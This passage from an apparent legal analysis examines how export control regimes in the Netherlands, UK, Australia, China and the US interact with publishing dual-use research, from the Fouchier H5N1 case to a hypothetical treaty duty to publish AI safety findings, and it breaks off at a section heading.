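The court also rejected the basic-research argument. CIDRAP's *Dutch court affirms limit on publishing H5N1 findings* (2013) reports the court's view that making the virus airborne was "a practical goal". The judges added that scientists could not decide for themselves whether their work was basic. If they could, the Netherlands might fail to meet its obligations under UN Security Council Resolution 1540, which requires every country to have controls against the spread of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons.

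The point about who decides is persuasive, because export controls would achieve little if any exporter could claim the exemption without review. The court's view of Fouchier's purpose is more doubtful. His team made the virus airborne to learn how transmission works, and the definition concerns what the research is "primarily" for. Most experiments involve making or changing something, and if every such step counted as a practical goal, little laboratory research would be exempt.

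The government had some evidence that the work was applied. Fouchier had said publicly that the results would help countries detect dangerous viruses early and test vaccines. Koos van der Bruggen, a Dutch political scientist who had helped develop a biosecurity code for researchers, thought Fouchier's descriptions of his aims were inconsistent. Enemark sees a general problem, since a scientist can call a project applied when asking for money and basic when facing export controls.

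On the court's reasoning, the public-domain exemption protects people who repeat a result but seldom its first publication, because a paper worth publishing normally contains something new. An author with new findings about a listed pathogen therefore has to rely on the basic-research exemption or get a license.

Fouchier warned that hundreds of scientific papers a year might need permits, because the regulation applied throughout the EU. That could happen only if other authorities adopted the same interpretation, and a Dutch district court cannot bind courts in Germany or France. The ruling also applied only to listed pathogens. Fouchier said it would not affect his planned research on H7N9, another bird flu virus, which was not listed at the time.

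Grant reported in *H5N1 Researcher Continues Legal Battle* that Erasmus appealed. The Court of Appeal in Amsterdam annulled the district court's ruling in the summer of 2015. Enemark dates the decision to 18 June, while other accounts give 22 June or 15 July. The appeal court held that the district court should not have considered the case, because Fouchier had applied for a license and received it, and so had suffered no damage that a court needed to remedy. It did not decide whether the research was basic or whether the government could require a license.

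### What the appeal left standing

The annulment removed the Haarlem judgment but left the government's interpretation of the law in place. Erasmus could no longer lose a later case because of that judgment, and the government could not cite it as precedent. But no higher court had said that scientists may send such papers abroad without a license. In 2015 van der Bruggen told Arms Control Law that, in the common view, the same rules still applied as in 2011 and scientists still had to ask. That August, the Dutch government told a Biological Weapons Convention meeting that the courts had vindicated its approach, but this overstated a procedural ruling.

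A researcher who wants a real answer would have to go to court, either before applying for a license or after the government refuses one. A lawsuit can take years, as Fouchier's did, and a scientist who publishes without a license risks prosecution. At the same meeting, van der Bruggen (2015), in *Gain-of-Function Debate*, described a "continuing lack of clarity" about the legal basis for licensing such publications.

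The case also left open whether the journal's location matters. The European Society for Virology's *ESV letter on Gain of function GOF research in Virology* (2015) said it was unclear whether Fouchier could have published in a European journal without a license. Van der Bruggen thought that an author who published entirely within the EU should not formally need one. But readers outside the EU can usually open a European journal's website, and the regulation counts making technology available to them electronically as an export, so a distinction based on the publisher's location would be hard to apply to an online paper.

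The Dutch government admitted in September 2012 that it had no policy for handling dual-use research at the funding, research or publication stage. The Royal Netherlands Academy of Arts and Sciences recommended a permanent advisory board, but ministers rejected the idea in October 2014 because they thought existing government offices had enough expertise.

In 2017, Enemark called for official guidance on what basic research means. The Commission's 2021 guide and the 2021 regulation both use the old definition, so a Dutch author with a similar paper today would face much the same question. Enemark also objected that the regulation only let a government allow full publication or stop it. He argued that a government should also be able to license the release of a paper to selected experts.

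### The United Kingdom

The United Kingdom kept Regulation 428/2009 after leaving the EU, and the dual-use section of the UK government's *UK export control list 2025* (2025) still comes from that regulation, with amendments up to 2025. The list exempts public-domain information, basic scientific research and the minimum information needed for patent applications. A British court could therefore face the question that the Amsterdam court avoided, under nearly the same wording, and would not have to follow any Dutch ruling.

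Section 8 of the Export Control Act 2002 gives British researchers some protection that the EU regulation does not mention. Ministers' orders under the Act may not regulate communication in the ordinary course of scientific research, or making information generally available to the public, unless the interference is necessary and no more than necessary. Section 8 does not distinguish between basic and applied research. It is less clear whether it also limits controls that come from the old EU regulation. The control list has no general entry for AI model weights.

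### Australia after 2024

Australia's older rules resembled the European ones. The nuclear note in the *Defence and Strategic Goods List 2021* (2021) exempts information in the public domain and basic scientific research, in the same words as the EU's nuclear note.

The Defence Trade Controls Amendment Act 2024 brought Australia's export controls closer to the American system. It created an offence of supplying listed technology to certain foreign persons inside Australia without a permit, which resembles the deemed export rule. It also removed permit requirements for many transfers to the United States and the United Kingdom. After universities raised concerns about the new offences, the government included an exception for fundamental research, similar in principle to NSDD-189. The exception covers basic and applied research if the researchers intend to disclose the results publicly or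 would ordinarily publish them, and no defence or security restriction prevents this.

Under Australia's Defence Trade Controls Act, a person needs approval to publish controlled military technology. Publishing dual-use technology generally needs no approval, but the defence minister can prohibit a particular publication. An Australian virologist in Fouchier's position would therefore probably be free to publish unless the minister intervened. The dual-use list has no general entry for AI model weights.

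### China

China is outside the Wassenaar Arrangement and has two systems that can affect AI research. One is the Export Control Law, which took effect in December 2020 and covers military, nuclear and dual-use items, including related technical data. The law applies when someone sends a controlled item abroad or when a Chinese citizen or organisation provides one to a foreigner, so discussing controlled technical data with a foreigner in Shanghai might be covered.

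The law has no general exemption for fundamental research, basic research or published information. A particular control list or notice may contain one, so a Chinese researcher has to check the rules for the specific technology. The law also does not specify whether publication is an export, but a public post provides the information to foreigners.

The second system is the Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export, which is based on China's foreign trade rules. Exporters need a licence for restricted technologies. In August 2020 the commerce and science ministries added several AI technologies, including methods for recommending personalised content and for "interactive interfaces" such as speech systems. Unlike the Western lists, the catalogue names some kinds of AI algorithm. Many observers connected the additions to American pressure on ByteDance to sell TikTok, which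 depends on a recommendation algorithm.

The foreign trade rules define a technology export as a transfer through trade, investment or economic and technical cooperation. A company that sells its algorithm clearly meets this definition. A scientist who gives an algorithm to a foreign co-author for a free paper is harder to classify, since a joint research agreement might count as technical cooperation.

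In practice, Chinese companies publish powerful models. According to the National Law Review, Z.ai released the weights of GLM-5.2 in June 2026 under a license that lets anyone reuse them, and Moonshot AI promised in July to release the weights of Kimi K3. This suggests that the authorities either do not regard general-purpose weights as restricted or tolerate their publication. Tolerance gives researchers less security than a written exemption, because officials can change their minds without amending the law.

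### The systems compared

This table covers unclassified civilian and dual-use research. The rules on helping weapons programs apply separately.

| System | Applied research exempt? | Can publishing need a license? | AI models or algorithms listed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wassenaar notes | No, only basic research | Left to national law | No general entry |
| United States (EAR) | Yes, if publishable and intended for publication | No, apart from some encryption software and gun files | BIS listed closed model weights in January 2025 but never enforced the control |
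| European Union | No, only basic research | Yes, on the Dutch government's interpretation | No general entry |
| United Kingdom | Not under the list, though the 2002 Act gives some protection | Possibly, for listed technology | No general entry |
| Australia | Yes, if publishable and free of security restrictions | Usually not, unless the minister prohibits it | No general entry |
| China | No general exemption in the statute | Unclear | Yes, some algorithms by use |

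Suppose an American professor, a Dutch researcher and a Chinese engineer write a paper on whether users can get a voice assistant to give dangerous advice. The professor designs the test, the researcher studies how the model represents a harmful request, and the engineer contributes an unpublished speech-interaction method from his company. All three work in their own countries and intend to publish everything.

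The American's drafts are fundamental research, so she can send them to both colleagues. The Dutch author probably has an applied aim and so may not qualify for the basic-research exemption, but he doesn't need it because his method is not on the EU list. The Chinese author's method may fall under the catalogue's entry on interactive interfaces. If it does, and the project counts as technical cooperation, he needs a license before he sends it to the others, even if he intends to publish it. Chinese law therefore restricts this paper the most. The other two could publish without waiting for him, but they would have to leave out his method.

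Now suppose the speech method is already public, and the Dutch author writes an appendix with new laboratory instructions for altering H5N1, to show what the assistant should refuse to explain. The American could have sent such an appendix to her co-authors without a license under the EAR if she intended to publish it. On the Dutch government's 2012 interpretation, the Dutch author needs a license before sending it to either co-author. Dutch law is now the first obstacle, and it may hold up the whole manuscript, as the ministers' treatment of Fouchier's joint paper with Kawaoka suggests. The Chinese author would need to check China's controls on pathogens before sending the draft back.

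## Would a treaty duty to publish conflict with export control law?

A treaty could try to remove these national obstacles by requiring each party to have AI safety findings published. No treaty known to be in force in December 2026 contains such a duty, so no government has yet had to choose between complying with one and enforcing an export control. But governments have begun to discuss sharing safety information, and anyone who drafts a publication duty will need to know which findings export law would bar from publication.

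### Existing agreements

The best-known AI treaty is the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, which covers human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It needs five ratifications, three of them from Council of Europe members, and takes effect at least three months after that, according to *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, on Kris Yotam's wiki. The European Union ratified it on 15 May 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026). In late October the EU was still the only one of 21 signatories to have done so, according to the Dutch government's Treaty Database entry *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*. The EU is not a member of the Council of Europe, so its ratification does not count towards the three. Even if four more signatories had ratified immediately, the convention could not have taken effect before February 2027.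 The United States signed it in September 2024 but has not ratified it.

The convention would not require anyone to publish a safety finding even if it were in force. Its transparency rules cover matters such as telling users that an AI system generated what they are reading, as TRT World's *Council of Europe adopts first global treaty on Artificial Intelligence* reported. Article 25 is closer to a duty to publish. Under it, parties should exchange useful information about AI's effects on human rights, including risks that researchers discover, but only "as appropriate", and governments can do this privately.

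Article 3 also lets a party exempt AI activities related to protecting its national security interests, although those activities must still respect international law and democratic institutions. National defence is outside the convention. A government that kept a finding secret because of its military value would therefore have a good argument that it had not breached the convention.

China has promoted a separate body. Stan (2026), in *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai*, reported in July that 29 countries had signed a treaty to establish it. Agreeing to found an organisation does not settle what its members must publish.

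The United States and China have mostly talked about warning each other. In September 2026 they agreed to set up a safety channel, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that the two governments would also work out how to share methods for testing advanced systems. VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026), citing Reuters, reported that their emergency mechanism for serious AI incidents was not yet operating. After the two presidents met, Bessent described an understanding that humans must always take part in military decisions, but no written statement included it, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. President Trump has also said the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. A few days after the summit,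 the head of the United Nations called on countries to establish AI safeguards within a year, according to Euronews' *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year* (2026).

Another recent agreement leans against publication. In November the United States and nine partners, including Britain, Japan and India, signed the San Francisco Declaration on protecting AI supply chains. VOA reports that the declaration's definition of sensitive technology includes "knowledge", and that the signatories agreed to cooperate against the theft and smuggling of AI technologies with serious national security implications. A country that signed both this declaration and a publication treaty would have to decide which knowledge to protect and which to publish.

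### A draft treaty that restricts publication

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American nonprofit that studies catastrophic risks from AI, has drafted a much more ambitious agreement in full. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose a coalition led by the United States and China that would stop anyone from building AI far more capable than people. They acknowledge that governments do not yet have the political will for it.

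The draft would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations. Governments would have to report runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations to a central technical body before the runs started, and hand over or make available all the training code and data. Inspectors representing the United States and China would have to be at the training facility and approve the run in writing. The technical body would pass everything it received to both governments.

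Article VIII would restrict research that brings superintelligence closer or makes violations harder to detect, such as ways to train general-purpose models with much less computing power. The technical body would sort this research into a controlled category, which governments would monitor, and a prohibited one, which they would ban. Parties must not share prohibited research, including by "publishing" it.

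The draft leaves some room for safety work. The technical body could authorise exceptions for safety evaluations and run its own tests on models. Its director-general could release detailed information to the public if this might be necessary to reduce the chance of human extinction, but nobody could require the director-general to do so. An appendix describes possible earlier steps, including "limited public disclosures" about emerging risks and yearly confidential exchanges between the United States and China about their most consequential systems.

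This draft would conflict with American law in a different way than a publication duty might. The EAR let anyone post a paper on a more efficient training method, but the draft would require the United States to ban such papers. Scher and colleagues suggest that the government could rely on the deemed export rule, the ITAR, and secrecy orders on patent applications. None of these gives officials general power to stop unclassified civilian papers. The deemed export rule covers releases to foreign persons before publication, and secrecy orders reach only people who apply for patents. Congress would have to pass a new statute, which would face the presumption against prior restraint.

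### The claimed conflict

Suppose that governments instead agreed on a treaty with a duty to publish AI safety findings. Someone who claims that it would conflict with export control law has to establish five things about at least one finding:

1. The treaty requires someone to publish it.
2. Export controls cover it before publication.
3. Publishing it needs government authorization.
4. No exemption applies.
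5. The treaty does not override the domestic rule.

Whether a treaty duty to publish conflicts with export control law depends on how much detail the treaty demands. A company could satisfy a duty to publish "the results of dangerous-capability tests" by publishing a score, which is not technology under the EAR. A duty to publish enough for other scientists to repeat the test would also cover the questions, the answers and the code.

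A treaty also normally places its duties on governments, so the United States would probably need a statute to make a private company publish. Until Congress passed one, a company would not break American law by keeping its findings private. Once it did, the company could challenge the statute under the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to compel speech as well as to suppress it.

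Most safety findings are subject to the EAR only because they are unpublished technology. Of the six findings considered earlier, only some of the biology answers and the details of how to develop a cyberattack were likely to match an entry on the Commerce list. The team could send the rest to most countries without a license, whether or not a treaty required it to.

### When publishing needs authorization

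A treaty duty to publish unclassified civilian findings would usually not conflict with export control law, because the EAR already allow a company to post such results on a public website without authorization.

This removes the legal conflict but does not make publication safe. A badly written duty could force a team to publish its most dangerous findings, and the EAR would not prevent this.

Authorization does matter for a few kinds of material:

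| Material | Permission needed to publish? | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary technology or software under the EAR | No | The researcher or employer |
| Source code for non-standard encryption | No, but the publisher must send a notice | The researcher or employer |
| Files ready for printing a gun | Usually a license, if people abroad can download them | Commerce |
| Technical data about military items | Yes, in the State Department's view | State or another responsible agency |
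| Restricted Data about nuclear weapons | Yes | Energy |
| Other classified information | Yes | The agency that classified it |

The requirement to get approval before publishing military technical data is less certain than the State Department suggests. Berkeley Lab's *Export Control Overview* (2020) reproduces the ITAR's list of ways information can enter the public domain, which includes bookstores, subscriptions, libraries and open conferences in the United States. Only the entry for "public release" mentions approval. An engineer could argue that she may therefore publish in a journal with open subscriptions without approval. She would be taking a serious risk, because the department maintains that she needs approval whichever route she uses.

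The government that signed the treaty also controls ordinary classified information. Most classification rests on presidential orders, so the president could have an agency declassify a finding to comply with the treaty. If the president refused, the obstacle to publication would be that decision rather than an export statute.

Restricted Data is harder to release because a statute governs it. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946, quoted by Scher and colleagues, let officials release such data if publication would not harm "the common defense and security". The present Act has a similar test. A promise to publish does not make a weapon design safer to release, so an official could not easily use the treaty to satisfy the test.

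The exemptions cover little of this material. The ITAR exempt fundamental research only at accredited American universities, and neither the EAR nor the ITAR exempt classified results.

Outside the United States, publishing may need authorization more often. In the Fouchier case, the Dutch government insisted on a license for a paper about a listed virus even though the author meant to publish it. A treaty duty to publish the same paper would conflict directly with that interpretation.

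### Sharing before publication

The EAR are more likely to conflict with a publication treaty while a finding is still private. The treaty would probably need foreign experts to check results, and they might see material that no one plans to publish.

The EAR's provision for submitted manuscripts does not mention treaty inspectors. This makes no difference if the finding qualifies as fundamental research, because the team may then share it with anyone. The omission matters for the material behind the finding, such as testing code, full logs, model weights and any answers the team has decided to withhold.

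The inspections that Scher and colleagues propose could conflict with export control law. Inspectors could read a company's training code at its own facility but could not take away data or storage devices. This protects the company from copying, but letting a Chinese inspector read the source code in Texas would still be a deemed export to China.

Most training code is probably EAR99, so this alone would not usually require a license. But the draft has each government base its verification on its intelligence services. The EAR's restrictions on foreign military intelligence also cover unlisted technology, and BIS reviews license applications under a presumption of denial. If the company knew that an inspector worked for Chinese military intelligence, it could need a license to show him even ordinary code.

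The draft also asks governments to set up a system for reporting accidental discoveries of restricted research, and to share the reports with a division in which every party has a representative. A laboratory that accidentally discovered a powerful new training method would have to describe it to foreign officials while keeping it from the public. The fundamental research exclusion could not cover that description, because the laboratory would no longer be free to publish the method.

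Whistleblowers could face a more direct conflict. The draft protects people who give credible evidence of violations to the coalition or to any party, and it forbids governments from retaliating with criminal charges. If an American engineer revealed a hidden training run by sending controlled technical files to Chinese officials, American export law could treat that as a crime, while the agreement would bar the government from prosecuting her.

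The yearly exchanges described in the draft's appendix would cause much less difficulty, because they would cover data center locations and each system's purpose, capabilities and hardware, but not its weights or algorithms. A statement that a model can find software flaws does not count as technology for finding them. The same distinction would apply if the United States and China carried out their plan to share testing methods. A general description of a test could go to Beijing without a license, but a file of unpublished answers about a listed pathogen might need one.

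### A review board with power to withhold

Governments would be reluctant to promise to publish every finding without first checking it for dangerous details, so they might create an international board that could hold back findings on security grounds. The board would make the treaty easier to accept, but it could cause researchers to lose the exclusion that lets them share their work before publication.

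Without a board, a duty to publish helps researchers qualify for the exclusion, which depends on whether they intend to publish and are free to do so. A company that is legally required to publish a result can show both more easily than if it had to point to its usual practice. It also cannot lawfully decide later to keep the result as a trade secret.

This changes if an international board can block publication on security grounds. BIS's *“Technology” or “software” that arises during, or results from, fundamental research* requires that researchers be free to publish "without restriction", and none of the reviews it permits resembles a security review by such a board. The closest is voluntary review by the United States government, but the board would not be part of that government, and its review would be mandatory.

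The University of California advises that research no longer counts as fundamental if the sponsor will review the results to consider whether to withhold them. A board's power to withhold results would probably have the same effect, even if the board never used it.

Suppose an American safety team wants to publish a paper and 300 biology answers, and submits them all to such a board, which has 60 days to review them. Twenty of the answers are new and may be technology for producing a listed pathogen. The board withholds four of those twenty and clears the rest.

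During the 60 days, the team is not free to publish the paper or the 300 answers, so all of them probably lose the exclusion. This makes no practical difference for the paper's scores or for answers that repeat textbooks, since those need no license anyway. But the team must check whether it needs a license before discussing any of the 20 new answers with its Indian colleague or sending them to a co-author in Britain. Without the board, the team could have shared all 20 freely.

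Submitting the answers for review may need a license. If the board has foreign members, giving them the 20 answers is an export or a deemed export. The team cannot rely on the exclusion for that transfer, because the board's power to withhold the answers has suspended the exclusion. A treaty that required the team to submit its findings within a few days could cause the team to violate the EAR before the review started.

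The other 16 new answers regain the exclusion when the board clears them, because the rule restores it once restrictions have expired. The four withheld answers stay subject to the EAR. Most results therefore lose the exclusion only temporarily, although a long review could disrupt an international project.

The definition of fundamental research uses the word "accepted", so researchers could reasonably argue that they had not accepted a restriction that a statute imposed on them. This argument does not solve the problem of intent to publish, because a researcher who must wait for a board's permission is not free to publish, even if she never agreed to this.

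Their better argument rests on the words "to the extent that". If the board could withhold only instructions for making listed pathogens, the team would remain free to publish everything else, and only those instructions should lose the exclusion. The argument fails if the board may withhold anything it considers dangerous, because it could then veto any part of the submission. How much of the exclusion the team loses therefore depends more on what the board may withhold than on how often it does so.

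BIS used to treat security review less strictly. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Government-sponsored research covered by contract controls* (2010) applied to research that the U.S. government funded under security controls, including a right to withhold publication. Researchers lost the exclusion only for exports that violated those controls. The rule would not have covered an international board either, but it shows that officials can review research for security without taking all of it out of the exclusion.

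### Which law prevails in the United States

The Constitution makes treaties part of the "supreme Law of the Land", alongside federal statutes. But American courts enforce a treaty directly only if it is "self-executing", meaning that it operates as domestic law without further legislation. A researcher who ignored the export regulations therefore might not be able to rely on a treaty in court.

The leading case is *Medellín v. Texas* (2008). José Medellín, a Mexican citizen on death row in Texas, had not been told of his right to contact his consulate. The International Court of Justice ruled in 2004 that the United States had violated the rights of Medellín and other Mexicans in the same position, and that American courts must reconsider their cases. President George W. Bush told state courts to comply.

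The Supreme Court held that the international ruling was not enforceable in American courts. Under the United Nations Charter, each member "undertakes to comply" with the international court's decisions, and the justices read this as a promise that governments would act in the future. They also held that the president could not turn such a promise into domestic law on his own. Nobody disputed that the United States had an obligation under international law, but Texas executed Medellín that August.

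A publication treaty would probably use similar language, such as a promise that each party "shall ensure" that its developers publish. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, parties are to enact or amend statutes where they need new penalties, which suggests that those provisions are not self-executing. They also note that Congress passed a separate Act in 1998 to carry out the Chemical Weapons Convention. The Senate often declares that a treaty is not self-executing when it consents to ratification. Without an implementing statute, the export rules would still bind researchers.

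When a self-executing treaty and a federal statute cannot both be obeyed, a court follows the newer one. The Supreme Court applied this later-in-time rule in *Whitney v. Robertson* (1888). A self-executing publication treaty that took effect in 2028 would therefore prevail over ECRA, which dates from 2018, but Congress could restore the control by passing another statute in 2029. Courts try to avoid such conflicts by reading statutes consistently with the country's international obligations whenever the wording allows. That approach, which dates from *Murray v. Schooner Charming Betsy* (1804), might help a researcher when an export rule is ambiguous.

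No treaty can override the Constitution, as a plurality of the Supreme Court explained in *Reid v. Covert* (1957). A treaty that banned publishing AI research would face the same First Amendment test as a statute that did so.

Presidents also make international agreements without the Senate's two-thirds vote, known as executive agreements. One that Congress approves by statute can change earlier statutes. One that rests on the president's authority alone is much weaker. In *United States v. Guy W. Capps, Inc.* (1953), a federal appeals court refused to enforce an executive agreement with Canada on potato imports because the agreement bypassed a procedure set by Congress. The Supreme Court affirmed on other grounds.

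A president could still do much to carry out a publication agreement, because most export control rules are regulations. Within the limits of their statutes, Commerce could issue licenses or amend the EAR, and the State Department could approve the release of military data. The executive branch could therefore remove much of the possible conflict by changing its own rules. But the president could not override the Atomic Energy Act this way, or force a private company to publish without legal authority.

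Under Article 27 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a country may not use its internal law to justify failing to perform a treaty. The United States has signed but not ratified that convention, though it accepts much of it as customary law. An American court can therefore be correct under domestic law to apply the export rule even when this puts the United States in breach of the treaty.

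### A breach abroad without an offence at home

Suppose an American company tests a general-purpose language model and finds that it can combine public sources into a correct, previously secret detail of a nuclear weapon. Suppose also that the United States has ratified a treaty that requires each party to ensure publication of serious findings within 90 days, including the prompts and the model's answers. The treaty is not self-executing and has no national security exception.

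The company's lead researcher asks the Energy Department for permission to publish the test record. Officials conclude that the model's answer is Restricted Data and refuse. She could probably publish a general statement that the model had failed a nuclear safety test, but not the answer that proves it. The EAR's exclusions do not help her because the restriction comes from nuclear secrecy law rather than ordinary export controls.

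She obeys the refusal, and the 90 days pass. She has committed no offence under American law, and no American court would order her to publish. If she posted the answer anyway, the treaty would probably not protect her from prosecution. She could challenge the government's claim that a privately generated weapon detail is automatically secret, but that defence would rest on the Constitution, not the treaty. The appeals court did not decide the issue in *The Progressive*.

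Another party to the treaty, such as Japan, could complain that the United States had failed to ensure publication. The United States could not defend itself by citing the Atomic Energy Act. It would be responsible for the breach even though the researcher, officials and courts had all followed domestic law.

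## Ways to make a publication duty and export controls compatible

Japan could complain in that example because the treaty had no security exception. Governments drafting a publication treaty could include one. They could also let developers redact what they publish or send hazardous details to a confidential international body, or they could change national export rules to fit the treaty.

Suppose an American company tests whether its newest model can help someone grow a virus on the Commerce list. A two-page summary gives the score and describes the method in general terms. An annex contains the questions, the model's answers and the graders' comments. Some answers solve practical problems that no published source solves, so they are probably controlled technology, though none is classified. A treaty obliges the United States to ensure that the company publishes the finding within 90 days,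 with enough evidence for other scientists to check it.

The company can publish the summary without difficulty. It could also post the annex under the EAR, but that would be reckless. If it keeps the annex private, the United States breaches the treaty, and the company may need a license to show the annex to a foreign expert. A good design would excuse the company from publishing the annex and still let someone abroad check it.

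### A security exception in the treaty

The best-known model is Article XXI of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the 1947 treaty that still underlies the World Trade Organization's rules on goods. Paragraph (a) lets a government withhold "any information the disclosure of which it considers contrary to its essential security interests". Later treaties copied these words almost exactly, including the WTO's intellectual property agreement (IPPT, *Article 73*) and the Caribbean Community's treaty (CARICOM, *Article 225*).

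The United States soon used the clause to protect its export controls. In 1949 Czechoslovakia complained that American export licensing discriminated against it, and the United States refused to name the goods it considered most strategic. The other members rejected the complaint.

If the publication treaty had a similar clause, the United States could declare the annex a security matter and avoid a breach. The drafters would have to adapt the wording, because GATT's clause concerns information a government supplies, while the treaty concerns information a company publishes. The clause would only release the United States from its duty. It would not give officials power to stop the company from posting the annex, nor would it help the company send the annex to a reviewer in Britain.

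The words "it considers" raise the question of who judges whether a security claim is genuine. The United States told a WTO panel that each member decides this for itself and that no panel can review the decision, according to a submission quoted in *The Conundrum of the Essential Security Exception*. The law review version of the paper argues that the text does not support this position.

The panel was hearing a dispute over Russia's restrictions on Ukrainian goods crossing Russian territory. It held that it could review Russia's claim under Article XXI, but then accepted the claim. WTO members adopted the ruling on 26 April 2019, and tralac, a trade law centre in South Africa, sees it as part of a move away from leaving Article XXI to governments. In 2022 other panels rejected American security arguments for tariffs on steel and aluminium. The United States appealed to the WTO's Appellate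 Body, which no longer had any members, so the rulings never became binding.

These cases concerned paragraph (b), which covers security measures and lists the circumstances that justify them, such as war or trade in weapons. A panel can check whether a war exists. Paragraph (a), on information, has no such list, so a panel could check little beyond whether the government was acting in good faith. It would also have to judge whether a document should be secret when the government refused to show it the document.

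An exception copied from GATT could therefore cover too much. The United States could withhold the annex and then claim that the summary was also a security matter, because rivals could use a high score to choose which model to steal. Drafters could reduce this risk by replacing "it considers" with a factual test, such as whether the information would materially help someone make a weapon. They could also state that the exception never covers the summary.

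### Redaction by the developer

California and New York have laws that require AI developers to publish safety information but let them redact some of it. California's SB 53 applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. If such a developer has annual revenue above $500 million, it must publish summaries of its catastrophic-risk assessments and their results by the time it deploys a new model. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) lets developers make redactions "necessary to protect" their trade secrets, their cybersecurity, public safety or national security, "or to comply with any federal or state law". They must "describe the character and justification of the redaction", as far as the reason for secrecy allows, and keep the redacted text for five years.

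New York's RAISE Act has almost the same redaction clause. The governor signed the original Act in December 2025 and an amendment on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amending bill, the New York State Assembly's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), repeats California's grounds for redaction, including compliance with "any federal or state law". Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* confirms that developers must explain their redactions and keep the original text. The earlier version would also have required developers to show unredacted safety documents to the state's attorney general and its homeland security division, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025).

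The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but companies that follow it can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists Anthropic, Google and OpenAI among the signatories. Under the safety chapter of the Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), signatories publish summaries of their model reports where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. They may leave out commercial secrets and anything that would make their safeguards less effective.

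Under a treaty with a similar clause, the company would publish the summary and remove the annex. It would add a sentence explaining that it had withheld laboratory instructions to protect public safety. It could not easily cite compliance with federal law as its reason, because the EAR do not forbid publishing the annex. That reason would matter more for Restricted Data or, in the State Department's view, for military technical data. In the Netherlands, a clause that mentioned national law could excuse a virologist who was waiting for an export license.

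SB 53 would not require the company to publish the annex even without the redaction clause, because the law requires only summaries. California therefore avoids most conflicts with export controls by requiring little detail. Developers would rely on redaction much more under a treaty that also required checkable evidence.

The main weakness is that the company makes the first decision about what is "necessary". It might remove an embarrassing score and say it was protecting its cybersecurity. SB 53 discourages this by prohibiting materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, although it excuses reasonable statements made in good faith. But the redaction clause does not give anyone outside the company a right to read what the company removed. New York's earlier version was better because state officials could have compared the redacted and unredacted texts.

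There is no official count of how often developers redacted, or why, in the first year of these rules. New York's Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. California's emergency services office must begin reporting annually on the same date, but its reports will cover safety incidents, not redactions.

Redaction also doesn't solve the export problem when a foreign regulator wants the full text. Signatories of the EU code must have detailed descriptions of their evaluations ready for the EU's AI Office, according to the copy on artificialintelligenceact.eu. An American company that sent unpublished virus instructions to Brussels would be exporting them, even if European officials kept them secret. The code also lets companies redact incident reports only as far as "other Union law" requires, which doesn't include American export law. A company has only five days to make its first report of a serious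 cybersecurity breach, which leaves little time to get a license.

### Confidential disclosure to an international body

The Chemical Weapons Convention offers a way to check information that governments will not publish. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) inspects chemical plants, and the convention's confidentiality annex governs how it handles the information it collects. It may request only the minimum it needs. Governments can mark information as confidential, and staff sign secrecy agreements that last for five years after they leave. The OPCW may publish general information about how the convention is working, but it normally needs a country's consent to release information about that country. A special commission considers disputes between a member and the organisation over leaks.

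An AI safety body could work in a similar way. The company would publish its summary and send the annex to the body, whose virologists would check that the evidence supported the score. The body would then publish its verdict without the instructions. If the body could read the annex but not block publication, its review would not make the researchers lose the fundamental research exclusion, as a review board's veto could.

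Sending the annex to foreign virologists would still be an export. The EAR have a license exception for international inspectorates, but it applies only to the OPCW, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and Euratom, the European nuclear agency (15 CFR 740.11, reproduced in eCFR's *Governments, international organizations, international inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention*). For the two nuclear agencies, it covers goods and software but not technology. For the OPCW, it also covers technology relating to an inspection site, including what foreign inspectors learn by looking at American equipment or talking to staff. BIS applies this part on condition that business information stays confidential.

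Other parts of section 740.11 would not help an AI safety body much:

- **Cooperating governments.** An intergovernmental body qualifies only if all its members are on BIS's list of cooperating governments. The United Nations and the World Bank do not qualify, and nor would an AI body that included China.
- **Cooperative programs.** A company can send items to an international organisation under an agreement with the U.S. government, if it has a contract with a federal agency and written permission. But this part excludes items that BIS controls because of chemical or biological weapons. It might cover a cybersecurity finding, but not the virus annex.
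- **Exports by a federal agency.** An agency can export items to carry out a program with an international organisation if the program is authorised by law, and this part has no general exclusion for biology.

The last of these has the best chance of working under the present rules. The company could give the annex to a federal agency inside the United States without exporting anything, and the agency could send it to the body. However, an agency may not use this provision merely to forward a private company's material, so it would have to run the disclosure program itself. This arrangement suits a treaty that places its duties on governments.

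A leak of the annex could help someone produce a virus. That is more dangerous than most leaks from a chemical inspection, which might harm a factory's owner by revealing how it makes paint. Scher and colleagues accept leaks of sensitive information as one of the drawbacks of verifying their proposed agreement, which the United States and China would initially govern through an executive council. An AI safety body could lower the risk by letting its experts read the annex only in a secure room in the United States, without taking a copy. Letting them read it would still be a deemed export.

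A confidentiality rule could also prevent the body from publishing its own findings. If its experts found that the company had understated the danger, a rule like the OPCW's would normally require American consent before the body could say so publicly. The treaty could avoid this problem by always allowing the body to state whether it agreed with the summary, without giving its reasons.

### A license exception or statute for safety findings

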